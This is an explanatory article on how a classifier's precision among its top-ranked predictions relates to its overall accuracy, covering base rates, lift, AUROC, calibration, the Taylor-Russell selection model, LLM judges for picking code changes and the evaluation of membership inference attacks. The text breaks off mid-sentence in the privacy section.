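# Precision among a classifier's most confident predictions versus its overall accuracy

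## Accuracy, base rates and precision among the top k

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as malignant and benign tumours, or borrowers who repay and borrowers who default. The positive class is usually the one somebody is looking for, and the other is the negative class. Accuracy is the share of all the model's predictions that are correct. Precision at k is the share of actual positives among the k cases that the model ranks as most likely to be positive.

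A model's precision among its top k predictions can differ greatly from its overall accuracy on the same data. A classifier that is right on 62 percent of all cases can be right on nine of the ten it ranks highest, because errors tend to cluster among ambiguous cases. People who evaluate models disagree about how to interpret this difference.

### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Most classifiers produce a yes or no in two steps. The model first gives each case a score, which is higher when the case looks more likely to be positive, and then calls the case positive if the score reaches a threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) write this as a simple rule in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. Lowering the threshold produces more positive calls from the same model but doesn't change how the cases rank by score.

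Each prediction has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a positive case that the model classifies as positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive case that it classifies as negative. A false positive (FP) is a negative case that it classifies as positive, and a true negative (TN) is a negative case that it classifies as negative.

A test set might contain 100 cases, of which 50 are positive. If a model flags 50 cases as positive and 31 of them are, it has 31 true positives (TP) and 19 false positives. The 50 unflagged cases then include 19 false negatives and 31 true negatives (TN). Accuracy is (TP + TN) / all cases, here 62 / 100, or 62 percent. Tossing a coin for each case would get about 50 percent.

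That comparison with the coin depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive, which is (TP + FN) / all cases, or 50 percent here. When the base rate is lower, high accuracy is easier to reach. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an extreme case in which 1 percent of cases are positive, so a rule that never predicts "positive" has an accuracy of 99 percent but finds none of them. Their main worked example is more instructive because it is less extreme. It has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The model correctly flags 80 of the positives but also flags 90 negatives, so its accuracy is 89 percent, compared with 90 percent for a rule that flags nothing.

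The true-positive rate is the share of positives that the model calls positive, TP / (TP + FN), and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it calls positive, FP / (FP + TN). In the 100-case example, the two rates are 62 and 38 percent. Accuracy is a weighted average across the two classes. It equals the base rate times the true-positive rate, plus the share of negatives times one minus the false-positive rate.

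Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). It is easy to confuse with the true-positive rate because both have true positives in the numerator. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish the two by timing. The true-positive rate is calculated among cases whose outcome turned out to be positive, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. Precision is calculated among cases the model has already flagged, so it fits the position of a doctor with a flagged patient.

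In the 100-case example, precision is also 62 percent, but only because 50 cases are positive and the model flags exactly 50. In Baygin and colleagues' 1,000-case example, the true-positive rate is 80 percent but precision is only 47 percent.

Recall, sensitivity and hit rate are names for the true-positive rate, and "positive predictive value" means precision. Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning*, warn that even "precision", "recall" and "accuracy" are defined differently in different sources, so it helps to check the formula.

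### Precision, recall and lift at k

To see what happens at the top of the ranking, suppose that the model's scores are probabilities and that it gives only three different ones:

| Cases, in order of score | Probability the model states | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 1 |
| Next 40 | 0.55 | 22 | 18 |
| Lowest 50 | 0.38 | 19 | 31 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the first 50 cases and is right on 31, as before. But nine of the ten highest-scored cases are positive. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) defines precision at k as the number of positive cases among the k highest-scored cases, divided by k. Precision at 10 is therefore 9/10, or 90 percent.

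Recall at k has the same numerator as precision at k, but its denominator is the number of positives in the whole set. Recall at 10 is 9 / 50, or 18 percent. The maximum is 20 percent, because ten picks can contain at most ten of the 50 positives.

Lift is precision at k divided by the base rate, here 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8. A random choice of k cases would achieve the base rate on average, so a lift of 1.8 means 1.8 times as many positives as random choice would find on average. Lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate, which is 2 here. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for models that predict which crystals are stable, calls lift the "discovery acceleration factor". About 33,000 of its 215,000 test crystals are stable, so the factor cannot exceed roughly 6.5. The best model reached 6.33 on the 10,000 crystals it ranked most stable.

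A model can have high lift but low precision, or the reverse. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) gives the example of a city looking for homes with lead hazards. If 5 percent of homes have them and 30 percent of the inspections that a model recommends find one, the lift is 6, but 70 percent of the recommended inspections find nothing. In the 100-case example, only 10 percent of the ten picks are wrong, but the lift is less than 2.

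For a fixed k and a fixed set of cases, precision at k, recall at k and lift all rank two models the same way. Recall at k is precision at k multiplied by k and divided by the number of positives, and lift is precision at k divided by a constant. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) point out in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* that improving one improves the others.

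These measures are commonly used in information retrieval. Tasche (2018), in *A plug-in approach to maximising precision at the top*, quotes the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims, who explained in 2005 that most users of a web search engine look only at the first few links, so evaluators measure precision on a small number of results, such as ten. Someone searching an archive may care more about recall, the share of all relevant documents that appear in, for example, the first 100 results. Tasche also proves that ranking cases by their true probability of being positive gives the best possible precision and recall at the top. Models can only estimate these probabilities, but the proof means that selecting the top cases well doesn't require a special kind of score.

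A weakness of a fixed k is that it becomes a stricter cut as the set grows. Ten cases are the top tenth of a set of 100 but the top thousandth of a set of 10,000. Tasche cites Boyd and colleagues, who therefore proposed in 2012 to judge models on a top fraction of cases instead.

### The whole ranking and the stated probabilities

Accuracy and precision at k each measure performance at a single cutoff, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes it across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 means no ability to tell the classes apart and 1 means perfect separation.

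AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive has the higher score, with each tie counted as one half. The 100-case example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. The total, including half counts for ties, is 1,620, so the AUROC is 1,620 / 2,500, or about 0.65.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91 on their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then have an estimate below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

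The problem there is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the table above, calibration is perfect. Of the 40 cases with a stated probability of 0.55, 22 are positive, and the other two rows also match.

The Brier score depends on both the order of the predictions and their calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, so lower is better. At a base rate of 50 percent, a model that assigns 0.5 to every case scores 0.25. The model in the table scores 0.226, which is not much better, despite its high precision at 10. If it assigned probabilities of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.10 in place of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.38, its accuracy, precision at 10 and AUROC would not change, but its Brier score would rise to 0.291, which is worse than the score for assigning 0.5 to every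 case.

### What "top" and "confident" can mean

So far "top" has meant the highest scores for the positive class. Many papers instead report results for a model's most confident predictions, where confidence is the probability the model gives to the label it predicts, positive or negative. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses the word this way. A case with a score of 0.38 is labeled negative with a confidence of 0.62, so it ranks above a case with a score of 0.55, which is labeled positive with a confidence of 0.55.

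Sorting by confidence therefore produces a different list from sorting by score. In the example, the 60 most confident predictions are the ten cases at the top of the ranking and the fifty at the bottom. The model is right on 9 of the top ten and 31 of the bottom fifty, or 67 percent overall. The 60 highest-scored cases contain about 35 positives, or 58 percent. Someone who needs 60 likely positives will find only ten candidates on the confidence list.

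In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models to sort short research pitches into four tiers, according to the standing of the journal that published the work. In management research, their best single model put 59.2 percent of pitches in the right tier, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. In every field they studied, accuracy was very high on the most confident predictions. Those predictions can include ones that a pitch belongs in the lowest tier, so their accuracy does not show how many of the pitches the model rates highest are truly exceptional. The researchers propose acting on confident predictions, whether favourable or unfavourable, and passing the rest to human reviewers, which is a form of abstention.

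"Top-k accuracy", a standard measure in image recognition, is based on ranking possible labels for a single item, not on choosing among cases. The ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories, and a photograph often shows several objects, so the image alone did not settle which one to name. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers therefore let each program give five labels per image and counted the answer as correct if one of them matched. *Rank4Class* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) relates this measure to precision at k. If the right label is among five guesses, top-5 accuracy is 1, but precision at 5 over the labels is 0.2 because the other four guesses are wrong. Allowing more guesses can never lower top-k accuracy, whereas selecting more cases usually lowers precision at k because the added cases are weaker.

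### Selection tasks

Precision at k suits selection tasks, in which someone has many cases, such as compounds to test, files to review or proposals to fund, but can act on only a fixed number of them. That number is the capacity, and k is set equal to it.

Rodolfa and colleagues worked on several such tasks with public agencies. A mental-health programme in Johnson County, Kansas, could reach 500 people in four months and wanted to find those most likely to be booked into jail within the next year. San Jose, California, had too few inspectors to visit all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties in a year. El Salvador's education ministry could not afford to support every student who might drop out. In Kansas, where the base rate was 12 percent, the model's picks contained more than four times as many true positives as a random selection would. In San Jose and El Salvador,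 they contained about twice as many.

Some tasks call for a separate decision on every case. A surgeon who uses ADNEX with its commonly recommended threshold of 10 percent decides about each woman based on her own risk, regardless of other patients' scores. In a selection task, the cases compete for a limited number of places. Schneider and colleagues show formally that whether a case counts towards precision at k depends on its rank relative to all the others, so the measure can't be computed for each case separately and then averaged. Flores and colleagues make the same distinction the first step in choosing a measure, and use intensive care beds as their example of a fixed quota.

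When only the ten highest-ranked of 100 cases are selected, the order of the other 90 doesn't affect the selection. A positive case in eleventh place is passed over, just like one in last place. If each of the 100 cases gets its own decision, most of the decisions are about those 90, so errors among them have consequences.

Evaluators mostly use the general measures. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), more than half of the papers used accuracy, and AUROC was the second most common measure. Organisations choosing among models to flag people for outreach also tend to use AUROC or mean squared error, according to *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026).

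*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives an example in which two models rank ten loan applicants, five of whom will repay. Model A ranks the repayers 1st, 3rd, 4th, 5th and 7th, and model B ranks them 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 7th and 9th. Model A has the higher AUROC, 0.80 against 0.72. If each model predicts that its top five applicants will repay, model A also has the higher accuracy, 80 percent against 60. But a lender who can fund only three loans would have two repaid by following model A and all three by following model B.

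## Why the top picks can be right more often than the average prediction

The model in the 100-case example makes 38 errors, 37 of them on the 90 cases it gives a probability of 0.55 or 0.38. The evidence on those cases is weak, so the model gets about four in ten of them wrong whichever label it chooses. These 90 cases count toward accuracy but not toward precision at 10.

For a calibrated model with a threshold of 0.5, the probability that a prediction is right equals the model's confidence in it. Expected accuracy is therefore the average confidence over all cases, here (10 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.55 + 50 × 0.62) / 100 = 0.62. Expected precision at k is the average probability of being positive among the top k cases, here 0.90. The top picks do better than the average prediction whenever expected precision at k is higher than expected accuracy. This is usually the case when positives and negatives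 are about equally common, but usually not when positives are rare, because most of the model's confident predictions are then negative.

### The Taylor-Russell model

In 1939, the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell calculated the size of the gap for employers who hire by test score. They called the proportion of hires who would turn out to be satisfactory the success ratio. This is the same as precision at k, where k is the number of people hired. *TaylorRussell*, Waller's documentation for a program that recomputes the 1939 tables, lists it as the positive predictive value.

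The model gives every case a score X and a true quality Y, which for a job applicant would be later performance. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and together they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r. At r = 0 the score carries no information about quality, and at r = 1 it ranks the cases perfectly. A case is positive if its quality reaches a bar b, which depends on the base rate. The employer selects it if its score reaches a threshold t, which depends on the share of cases to be selected. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to another program of this kind, gives the formula:

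success ratio = P(X ≥ t and Y ≥ b) / P(X ≥ t)

A higher threshold raises this ratio because cases with higher scores are more likely to be positive. Among cases with score x, quality is normally distributed with mean rx and variance 1 − r². The chance that such a case is positive is Φ((rx − b) / √(1 − r²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The success ratio is the average of this chance over the selected cases.

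With a base rate of 50 percent, b is 0, so a case with an average score has an even chance of being positive. If r = 0.5, the chance is 72 percent when the score is one standard deviation above the mean and 88 percent when it is two above.

Accuracy also has a simple formula if the threshold is the median score, so that the model calls half the cases positive. Picture each case as a point on a plane, with two independent standard normal coordinates, so that every direction from the centre is equally likely. X is the point's position along one line through the centre, and Y is its position along a second line, at an angle θ to the first. The correlation between X and Y is then cos θ. The model is wrong when X and Y have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges of the plane, each with angle θ. The error rate is 2θ/2π, or arccos(r)/π, and so

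accuracy = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the model is wrong on one case in three and its accuracy is 67 percent. The table gives the results of both formulas for four values of r, at a base rate of 50 percent.

| r | Accuracy, median threshold | Precision in top fifth | Precision in top tenth | Precision in top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
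| 0.35 | 61% | 70% | 74% | 84% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 78% | 84% | 94% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Two of these entries also appear as worked examples in the hiring literature. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives a success ratio of 0.697 for the top fifth at r = 0.35. In *Communicating Criterion-Related Validity Using Expectancy Charts*, Cucina, Berger and Busciglio (2017) use the top fifth at r = 0.70 as their example and read 0.90 from the original tables.

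As expected, errors are more common near the threshold, where the evidence is weak. At r = 0.5, the model is right only 53 percent of the time on the fifth of cases with scores nearest the threshold. The half of cases nearest the threshold contains almost two-thirds of the errors.

Selecting fewer cases can raise precision while lowering accuracy. At r = 0.35, a model that labels the top half positive has 61 percent accuracy and 61 percent precision. If it labels only the top fifth positive, precision rises to 70 percent, but accuracy falls to 58 percent because the model misses most of the positives. That 58 percent consists of true positives (13.9 percent of all cases) and true negatives (43.9 percent).

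The normal model predicts lower precision for the top picks than the 100-case example shows. An accuracy of 62 percent corresponds to r of about 0.37, which gives 75 percent precision in the top tenth and 85 percent in the top hundredth. Precision reaches the example's 90 percent only in the top one or two cases per thousand. So when a classifier with 62 percent accuracy is right on 90 percent of its top tenth, either chance has helped it, which a later section discusses, or its score works much better at the top than the normal model predicts.

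In the Taylor-Russell model, r is the correlation between two continuous quantities. *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes*, a textbook chapter on selection tests, also offers a shortcut that needs no tables. It calculates the share of true positives as BR × SR + r × √[BR(1 − BR) × SR(1 − SR)], where BR is the base rate and SR is the share selected. This is correct if r is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, selected and satisfactory, but using the Taylor-Russell r gives wrong answers. With r = 0.35 and a base rate of 50 percent, the shortcut puts precision in the top fifth at 85 percent instead of 70, because the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables is only about 0.20.

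### When positives are rare

According to the same chapter, a valid test raises the share of satisfactory hires most when the employer selects few applicants and about half of all applicants would be satisfactory. As the base rate falls, precision exceeds accuracy by less, and eventually falls below it.

Cucina and colleagues report that, with a base rate of 20 percent and a correlation of r = 0.50 between test scores and performance, 43.6 percent of the top fifth of scorers are truly in the top fifth on performance, compared with 4.2 percent of the bottom fifth. The test is clearly informative, yet most of its top picks are wrong. Calling the top fifth positive gives an accuracy of 77 percent, which is lower than the 80 percent from calling nobody positive. Even with r = 0.65, the correlation they cite between job performance and a combined test of mental ability and integrity, only 53 percent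 of the top fifth of scorers are truly top performers.

At a base rate of 5 percent, a rule that flags nobody is 95 percent accurate. A weak score has low precision at this base rate, even among its top picks. In the 1939 table reprinted in Investing in People's *The Taylor-Russell Tables*, a score with r = 0.15 has a precision of 0.09 in the top 5 percent of cases and 0.08 in the top 10 percent.

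A stronger score raises precision, but most of the picks are still wrong at r = 0.5. The success-ratio formula gives a precision of 19 percent in the top tenth, 24 percent in the top twentieth and 36 percent in the top hundredth. The same r gave 84 percent in the top tenth at a 50 percent base rate. r would have to be slightly above 0.8 for half of the top twentieth to be positive.

If the model with r = 0.5 flags the top 5 percent of cases, its accuracy is 92 percent, lower than if it flagged nobody. But its lift is almost 5, compared with less than 2 for the same score at a base rate of 50 percent. The model's average prediction is now right far more often than its top picks, but the top picks may still be very useful.

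### Where the normal model fails

The Taylor-Russell formula needs only three numbers (r, the base rate and the share selected) because it assumes that quality rises with the score at a constant rate and that the scatter around this trend is as wide for high scores as for low ones. Real scores often break one of these assumptions.

Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructed data sets of 1,000 people, each with a test score and a performance score from 0 to 50. Success means a performance score above 25. Two of the sets have the same correlation, 0.65, and the same share of correct decisions if the employer accepts everyone who scores above 25 on the test. In the first, everyone in the top four of ten test-score bands succeeds, while people with low test scores perform at every level, so there are almost no false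 positives but many false negatives. In the second, nobody rejected would have succeeded, but many of those accepted fail.

An employer can't tell the two tests apart by their correlation or accuracy, but one who needs reliable hires would want the first and should avoid the second. Allred suggests that the first pattern could arise if an aptitude test partly measures experience. Experienced people would then do well on both the test and the job, while some inexperienced people would score badly but learn at work and also do well.

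Accuracy itself seems less sensitive to the shape of the data. For two of Allred's other data sets, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.19, the arcsine formula predicts 91 and 56 percent correct decisions. The actual figures are 90 and 56 percent.

Precision among the top picks departs most from the normal model when the signal is confined to a few cases. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 cases are positive, and that a model can recognise only one telltale feature, which 100 cases have. Of those 100, 95 are positive. The other 900 include 405 positives, and the model can't tell them apart. If it calls the 100 positive and the rest negative, it is right on 95 + 495 = 590 cases, an accuracy of 59 percent. Its precision at 100 is 95 percent, whereas the normal model would predict 69 percent for the top tenth of a score with this accuracy.

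Suppose instead that the feature marks negatives, so that only five of the 100 cases that have it are positive. The other 900 include 495 positives. The model classifies those 900 as positive and the 100 as negative, and is again right on 590. But its top 100 are a random draw from the 900, so their expected precision is only 55 percent. The two models have the same accuracy on data with the same base rate, but their expected precision in the top 100 differs by 40 percentage points.

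From the 101st pick onwards, only 45 percent of the first model's selections are positive, which is worse than choosing from all cases at random. Its precision at 200 is therefore 70 percent. A normal model's precision would decline gradually, but this one's drops abruptly, and an evaluator who had measured only precision at 100 would have no warning of it.

Skewed scores cause a different problem, because stretching the scale unevenly changes r but leaves precision at k the same. Suppose X and Y follow the normal model with r = 0.5, and a program reports e to the power X instead of X. The ranking doesn't change, so precision in the top tenth stays at 84 percent. But the correlation between the reported score and quality drops to 0.38, and using 0.38 in the formula would give a predicted precision of 76 percent. Cucina and colleagues therefore advise transforming skewed data to a normal shape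 before calculating r.

The formula also overstates the success rate of the highest scorers, the group a selector relies on, if quality stops rising above a certain score. Fitting a curve and using its predictions as the score can correct the estimate, but it can't rank the top cases by quality if the original score doesn't.

Counting successes among the top cases directly, instead of using a model, requires no assumption about shape but does require many cases. Cucina and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 151 people each, with a true correlation of 0.26 and success defined as performance in the top fifth. On average, 31.2 percent of the top fifth of scorers succeeded, but the figure ranged from 0 to 65.2 percent across individual samples. The normal model's estimates vary much less, partly because it assumes the shape instead of estimating it from the data.

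### What accuracy alone guarantees

Without any assumption about the distribution, accuracy says surprisingly little about the top. Suppose that a model is right on a share a of n cases, and consider the k predictions in which it is most confident. It makes (1 − a)n errors altogether. At worst, as many of these as will fit are among the k, and at best, as many of the an correct predictions as will fit are. The accuracy among the k most confident predictions therefore lies between

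max(0, 1 − (1 − a)n/k) and min(1, an/k)

Since the errors could be arranged in either way without changing a, no tighter limits follow from accuracy alone.

If a model classifies 1,000 cases with 60 percent accuracy, it makes 600 correct predictions and 400 errors. Either group could fill all 100 places among the most confident predictions, so accuracy among those 100 can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. With 95 percent overall accuracy there are only 50 errors, so at least half of the 100 must be right. To guarantee 90 percent accuracy among the 100, the model could make no more than ten errors in all, which means an overall accuracy of at least 99 percent. The lower limit on accuracy among the top k predictions stays at zero until k exceeds the total number of errors, so overall accuracy guarantees least for the short lists that selectors use.

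These limits also apply to precision at k, as long as the model calls all k of its highest-scored cases positive. In Baygin and colleagues' 1,000-case example, the model is right on 89 percent of cases and makes 170 positive calls, of which 80 are true positives and 90 are false positives. Its precision at 50 could be anywhere from zero, if the 50 highest-scored cases are all false positives, to 100 percent, if they are all true positives.

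When the model calls the top k cases negative, it is right only about those that are negative. A lower limit on its accuracy among them is therefore an upper limit on the share that are positive, and vice versa. For example, a rule that flags nobody at a 5 percent base rate is right on 95 percent of cases. Even if all its errors fell in one tenth of the cases, it would be right on half of that tenth. So at most half of any tenth can be positive, whatever score ranks the cases.

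The range narrows considerably if we also assume that the chance of being positive never falls as the score rises. The highest-scored cases are then at least as likely to be positive as the flagged cases as a whole. At a base rate of 50 percent, with half the cases flagged, precision among the flagged cases equals accuracy. A model with 60 percent accuracy would therefore have an expected precision of at least 60 percent in its top tenth, instead of at least zero. This assumption is weaker than normality and often reasonable, but it fails for some classifiers, which are least accurate on their most confident predictions.

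### Floor, ceiling and pairwise judgments

Precision at k can be compared with the base rate, which random picks achieve on average, and with the highest possible value, min(1, positives/k). Picks based on a misleading score can fall below the base rate. The upper limit applies even to a perfect ranking, which has to fill the remaining places with negatives once the positives run out. If only one of ten candidates is positive, for example, precision at 3 can't exceed one third.

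Ji and Ding (2026) use both reference points in *Rehearse*, where testing each pick takes a lot of computation. They study autoresearch, in which an AI agent proposes changes to machine-learning code, tests each one with a full training run, and keeps those that improve the result. A language model judge compares two proposed changes before either has run. It sees each pair in both orders, because such judges tend to favour the option presented first, and its verdict counts only if the two answers agree.

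The judge's verdicts were right 79.5 percent of the time on 296 pairs in which one change had worked and the other hadn't. This is pairwise accuracy, but an agent choosing three proposals from ten needs precision at 3. Ji and Ding convert one into the other by simulating a tournament in which every proposal meets every other. Let q be the judge's accuracy when it reaches a verdict, and c its coverage, the share of pairs on which it reaches one. When a proposal that works meets one that doesn't, the one that works gets a vote with probability cq, the other gets a vote with probability c(1 − q), and neither does with probability 1 − c. When both proposals work or both fail, any vote goes to one of them at random. The three proposals with the most votes are chosen, with ties broken at random.

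With q = 0.795 and c = 0.824, the expected results for three picks from ten are:

| Proposals that work | Random choice | Judge | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 51.9% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 71.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 90.6% | 100% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 97.3% | 100% |

In the first row, only one proposal works, so precision at 3 can't exceed 33.3 percent. A precision of 27.6 percent means that the judge's three picks include that proposal 83 percent of the time. In the fourth row, precision at 3 is well above the accuracy of the individual comparisons because each proposal's rank combines nine of them. A working proposal receives about 4.9 votes on average and one that doesn't work about 2.5, so a single wrong verdict seldom moves a non-working proposal into the top three.

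The simulation treats the verdicts as independent, which probably makes averaging look more effective than it is. A real judge that overrates a useless idea is likely to prefer it to most of its rivals, and these repeated mistakes can move it to the top of the ranking. The figures in the table are therefore better read as estimates of the precision that 79.5 percent pairwise accuracy could produce if the verdicts were independent than as measurements of precision.

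Live experiments show that the judge's choices have some value. On nanochat, a small language-model training task, agents that proposed five changes and ran the first ended with a 6.9 percent improvement over their starting point, while agents that ran the judge's choice ended with 8.4 percent. Each figure is an average of five series of 100 training runs.

The conversion also needs a value of q that matches the decisions at hand. On a larger set of 366 pairs, which included some where both changes had worked, the judge's accuracy was 82.8 percent early in a research process and 56.9 percent once three or more successful changes had accumulated. The judge also reached a verdict on more of the later pairs, 85 percent compared with 76 percent early on. If q were 50 percent, the votes would carry no information and expected precision would equal the base rate, so at 56.9 percent most of the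 advantage in the table would be gone. The base rate also fell in the logs from which Ji and Ding took their pairs, from 70 percent of changes working in the first two rounds to 43 percent from the sixth round onwards. Giving the judge a short list of similar past attempts and their outcomes raised its accuracy at the later stage to 83.5 percent.

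## The case for judging a selector by its top picks

The argument for precision at k starts from the fact that the order of the unselected cases doesn't affect the selection. If two models select the same k cases, a measure that scores them differently reflects differences that nobody will act on.

Those differences can be large. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are positive and an organisation can act on 50. Two models rank the same 50 cases highest, in random order, and 40 of them are positive. Below those 50, the first model orders the cases at random, while the second puts all 60 remaining positives ahead of all 890 negatives. The first model's AUROC is about 0.69 and the second's is 0.99. With the best threshold for each, their accuracies are 93 and 99 percent. Yet the organisation finds the same 40 positives with either model.

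Someone who judges models by their top picks can accept that the second model has learned far more about the data. The extra knowledge doesn't help an organisation that acts on only the top 50 cases.

### With k fixed, only the true positives matter

Flores and colleagues show that, for a fixed k, ranking models by precision at k gives the same order as a ranking that also counts the positives each model misses and treats one kind of error as worse than the other.

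Let P be the number of positives in the dataset and TP the number among the k selected cases. The model selects exactly k cases, so it has k − TP false positives and P − TP false negatives. If each false positive costs c and each false negative costs 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1, the total cost is

c(k − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = ck + (1 − c)P − TP

Because c, k and P are the same for every model in the comparison, the total cost is a constant minus the number of true positives. The only way to improve a list of fixed length is to replace a negative with a positive. Each replacement removes one false positive, which saves c, and one false negative, which saves 1 − c, so the total cost falls by 1 regardless of c.

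In the example above, k is 50, P is 100 and TP is 40. If a missed positive costs four times as much as a wasted action, c is 0.2 and the total cost is 50. If a wasted action costs four times as much as a missed positive, c is 0.8 and the total cost is 20. A model with 41 true positives at the same k would reduce either total by one, so people who disagree about the relative costs can still agree on which model is better.

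When k is fixed, precision at k, recall at k and net benefit at k all rank models in the same order, which is also their order by total cost. Net benefit at k is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by their relative cost. Flores and colleagues consider it the better-founded measure because it makes the costs explicit.

Accuracy also gives the same ranking if every model flags exactly k cases. When c is one half, the total cost is half the number of errors, so the most accurate model is the one that finds the most positives. In the earlier example of ten loan applicants, model A was more accurate when each model flagged five. If each flags only three, the number of loans the lender can fund, model B is more accurate, with 80 percent against model A's 60 percent. The conflict between accuracy and precision at k therefore comes from the cutoff, since evaluators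 usually calculate accuracy by flagging every case with a probability above 0.5, however many cases that is.

The algebra assumes that all positives are equally valuable. If a city cared more about violations in a building with 200 homes than in one with three, an evaluator would have to add up the value of the violations found among the top picks instead of counting them. The algebra also applies only to lists of the same length, so it doesn't show whether acting on 50 cases is better than acting on 20, or on none.

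### Measures that don't follow selection

Most general-purpose measures, at their usual settings, don't rank models the same way precision at k does. Schneider and colleagues prove this for seven, including accuracy, the Brier score, log loss and expected calibration error. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

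The proof depends on a strict definition of alignment. A measure is aligned with top-k selection if there are weights for the values of k such that, on any dataset, the measure ranks models exactly as the weighted average of their precision at k does. Models that tie on this average must also tie on the measure.

Schneider and colleagues then consider a dataset with no positives. Precision at k is zero for every model and every k, so an aligned measure would have to be the same for all models. Suppose one model assigns every case a probability of 0.25 and another assigns every case 0.75. Their accuracies are 100 percent and zero, their Brier scores are 0.06 and 0.56, their log losses are 0.29 and 1.39, and their calibration errors are 0.25 and 0.75. All four measures differ between the two models even though the models are equal as selectors, so none of the measures is aligned.

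The result is correct, but it shows only that a general measure can rank one model above another when the two tie on selection. It doesn't show a general measure ranking the worse selector first, although the loan example does show this for accuracy and AUROC. It also doesn't show how often general measures and selection performance rank models differently on real data, or how many positives an organisation would lose by choosing its model with the Brier score.

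Schneider and colleagues also tested how often common measures rank models the same way as precision at k. They trained ten classifiers on each of five benchmark datasets, drew 100 different test sets, and compared the rankings. Most of the measures showed little or no agreement with precision at k. Chance may explain some of this, since models trained on the same data can be so similar that no ranking of them is stable. A later section covers studies that test the question in drug and materials screening, where selection is the actual goal.

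### Two attacks with the same accuracy

Judging models by their top picks has become a reporting norm in one part of privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Researchers use these attacks to audit how much a model reveals about that data. They evaluated the attacks mainly by accuracy or AUROC until Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that such averages miss what matters for privacy.

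Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1 percent of people and right half the time about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05 percent of the time about any given person. Their accuracies are equal, because 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. Among a million people, attack A is always right about a known 1,000, while attack B gives hardly any information about anyone. The researchers call the first exceptionally potent and the second practically useless.

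In their real example, they trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. A simple, well-known attack had a balanced accuracy of 60 percent, meaning its accuracy when half the test cases are members. But the attack was right only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of images it ranked most likely to be members, while it was right every time on the 1 percent it ranked least likely.

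This attack resembles the model in the previous section whose one informative feature marked negatives. Its accuracy comes largely from identifying non-members, so its top picks are useless to someone who wants to find members.

Carlini and colleagues also compared older attacks with their new one on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories. They set each attack's threshold so that only 0.1 percent of non-members were wrongly labeled as members, then measured the share of members it correctly identified. At this false-positive rate, an attack by Yeom and colleagues with a balanced accuracy of 78.0 percent identified 0.0 percent of members, while one by Long and colleagues with a balanced accuracy of only 54.5 percent identified 4.7 percent.

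The proof by Schneider and colleagues doesn't show reversals like these, but they are common in this comparison. The seven older attacks with results on both measures form 21 pairs, and in 17 of them the more accurate attack found fewer members. The new attack, however, came first on both measures, with a balanced accuracy of 82.6 percent and 27.6 percent of members found, so someone looking only for the best attack would have chosen it using either measure.

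### Why privacy researchers don't report precision

Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Like precision at k, this measure depends only on the top of the ranking, but the evaluator fixes the share of non-members wrongly labeled as members instead of the number of picks.

They prefer it to precision because precision depends on the base rate, and an auditor often doesn't know what share of the relevant population was in the training data. Test sets usually contain members and non-members in equal numbers, but only because researchers build them that way. If p is the base rate, then

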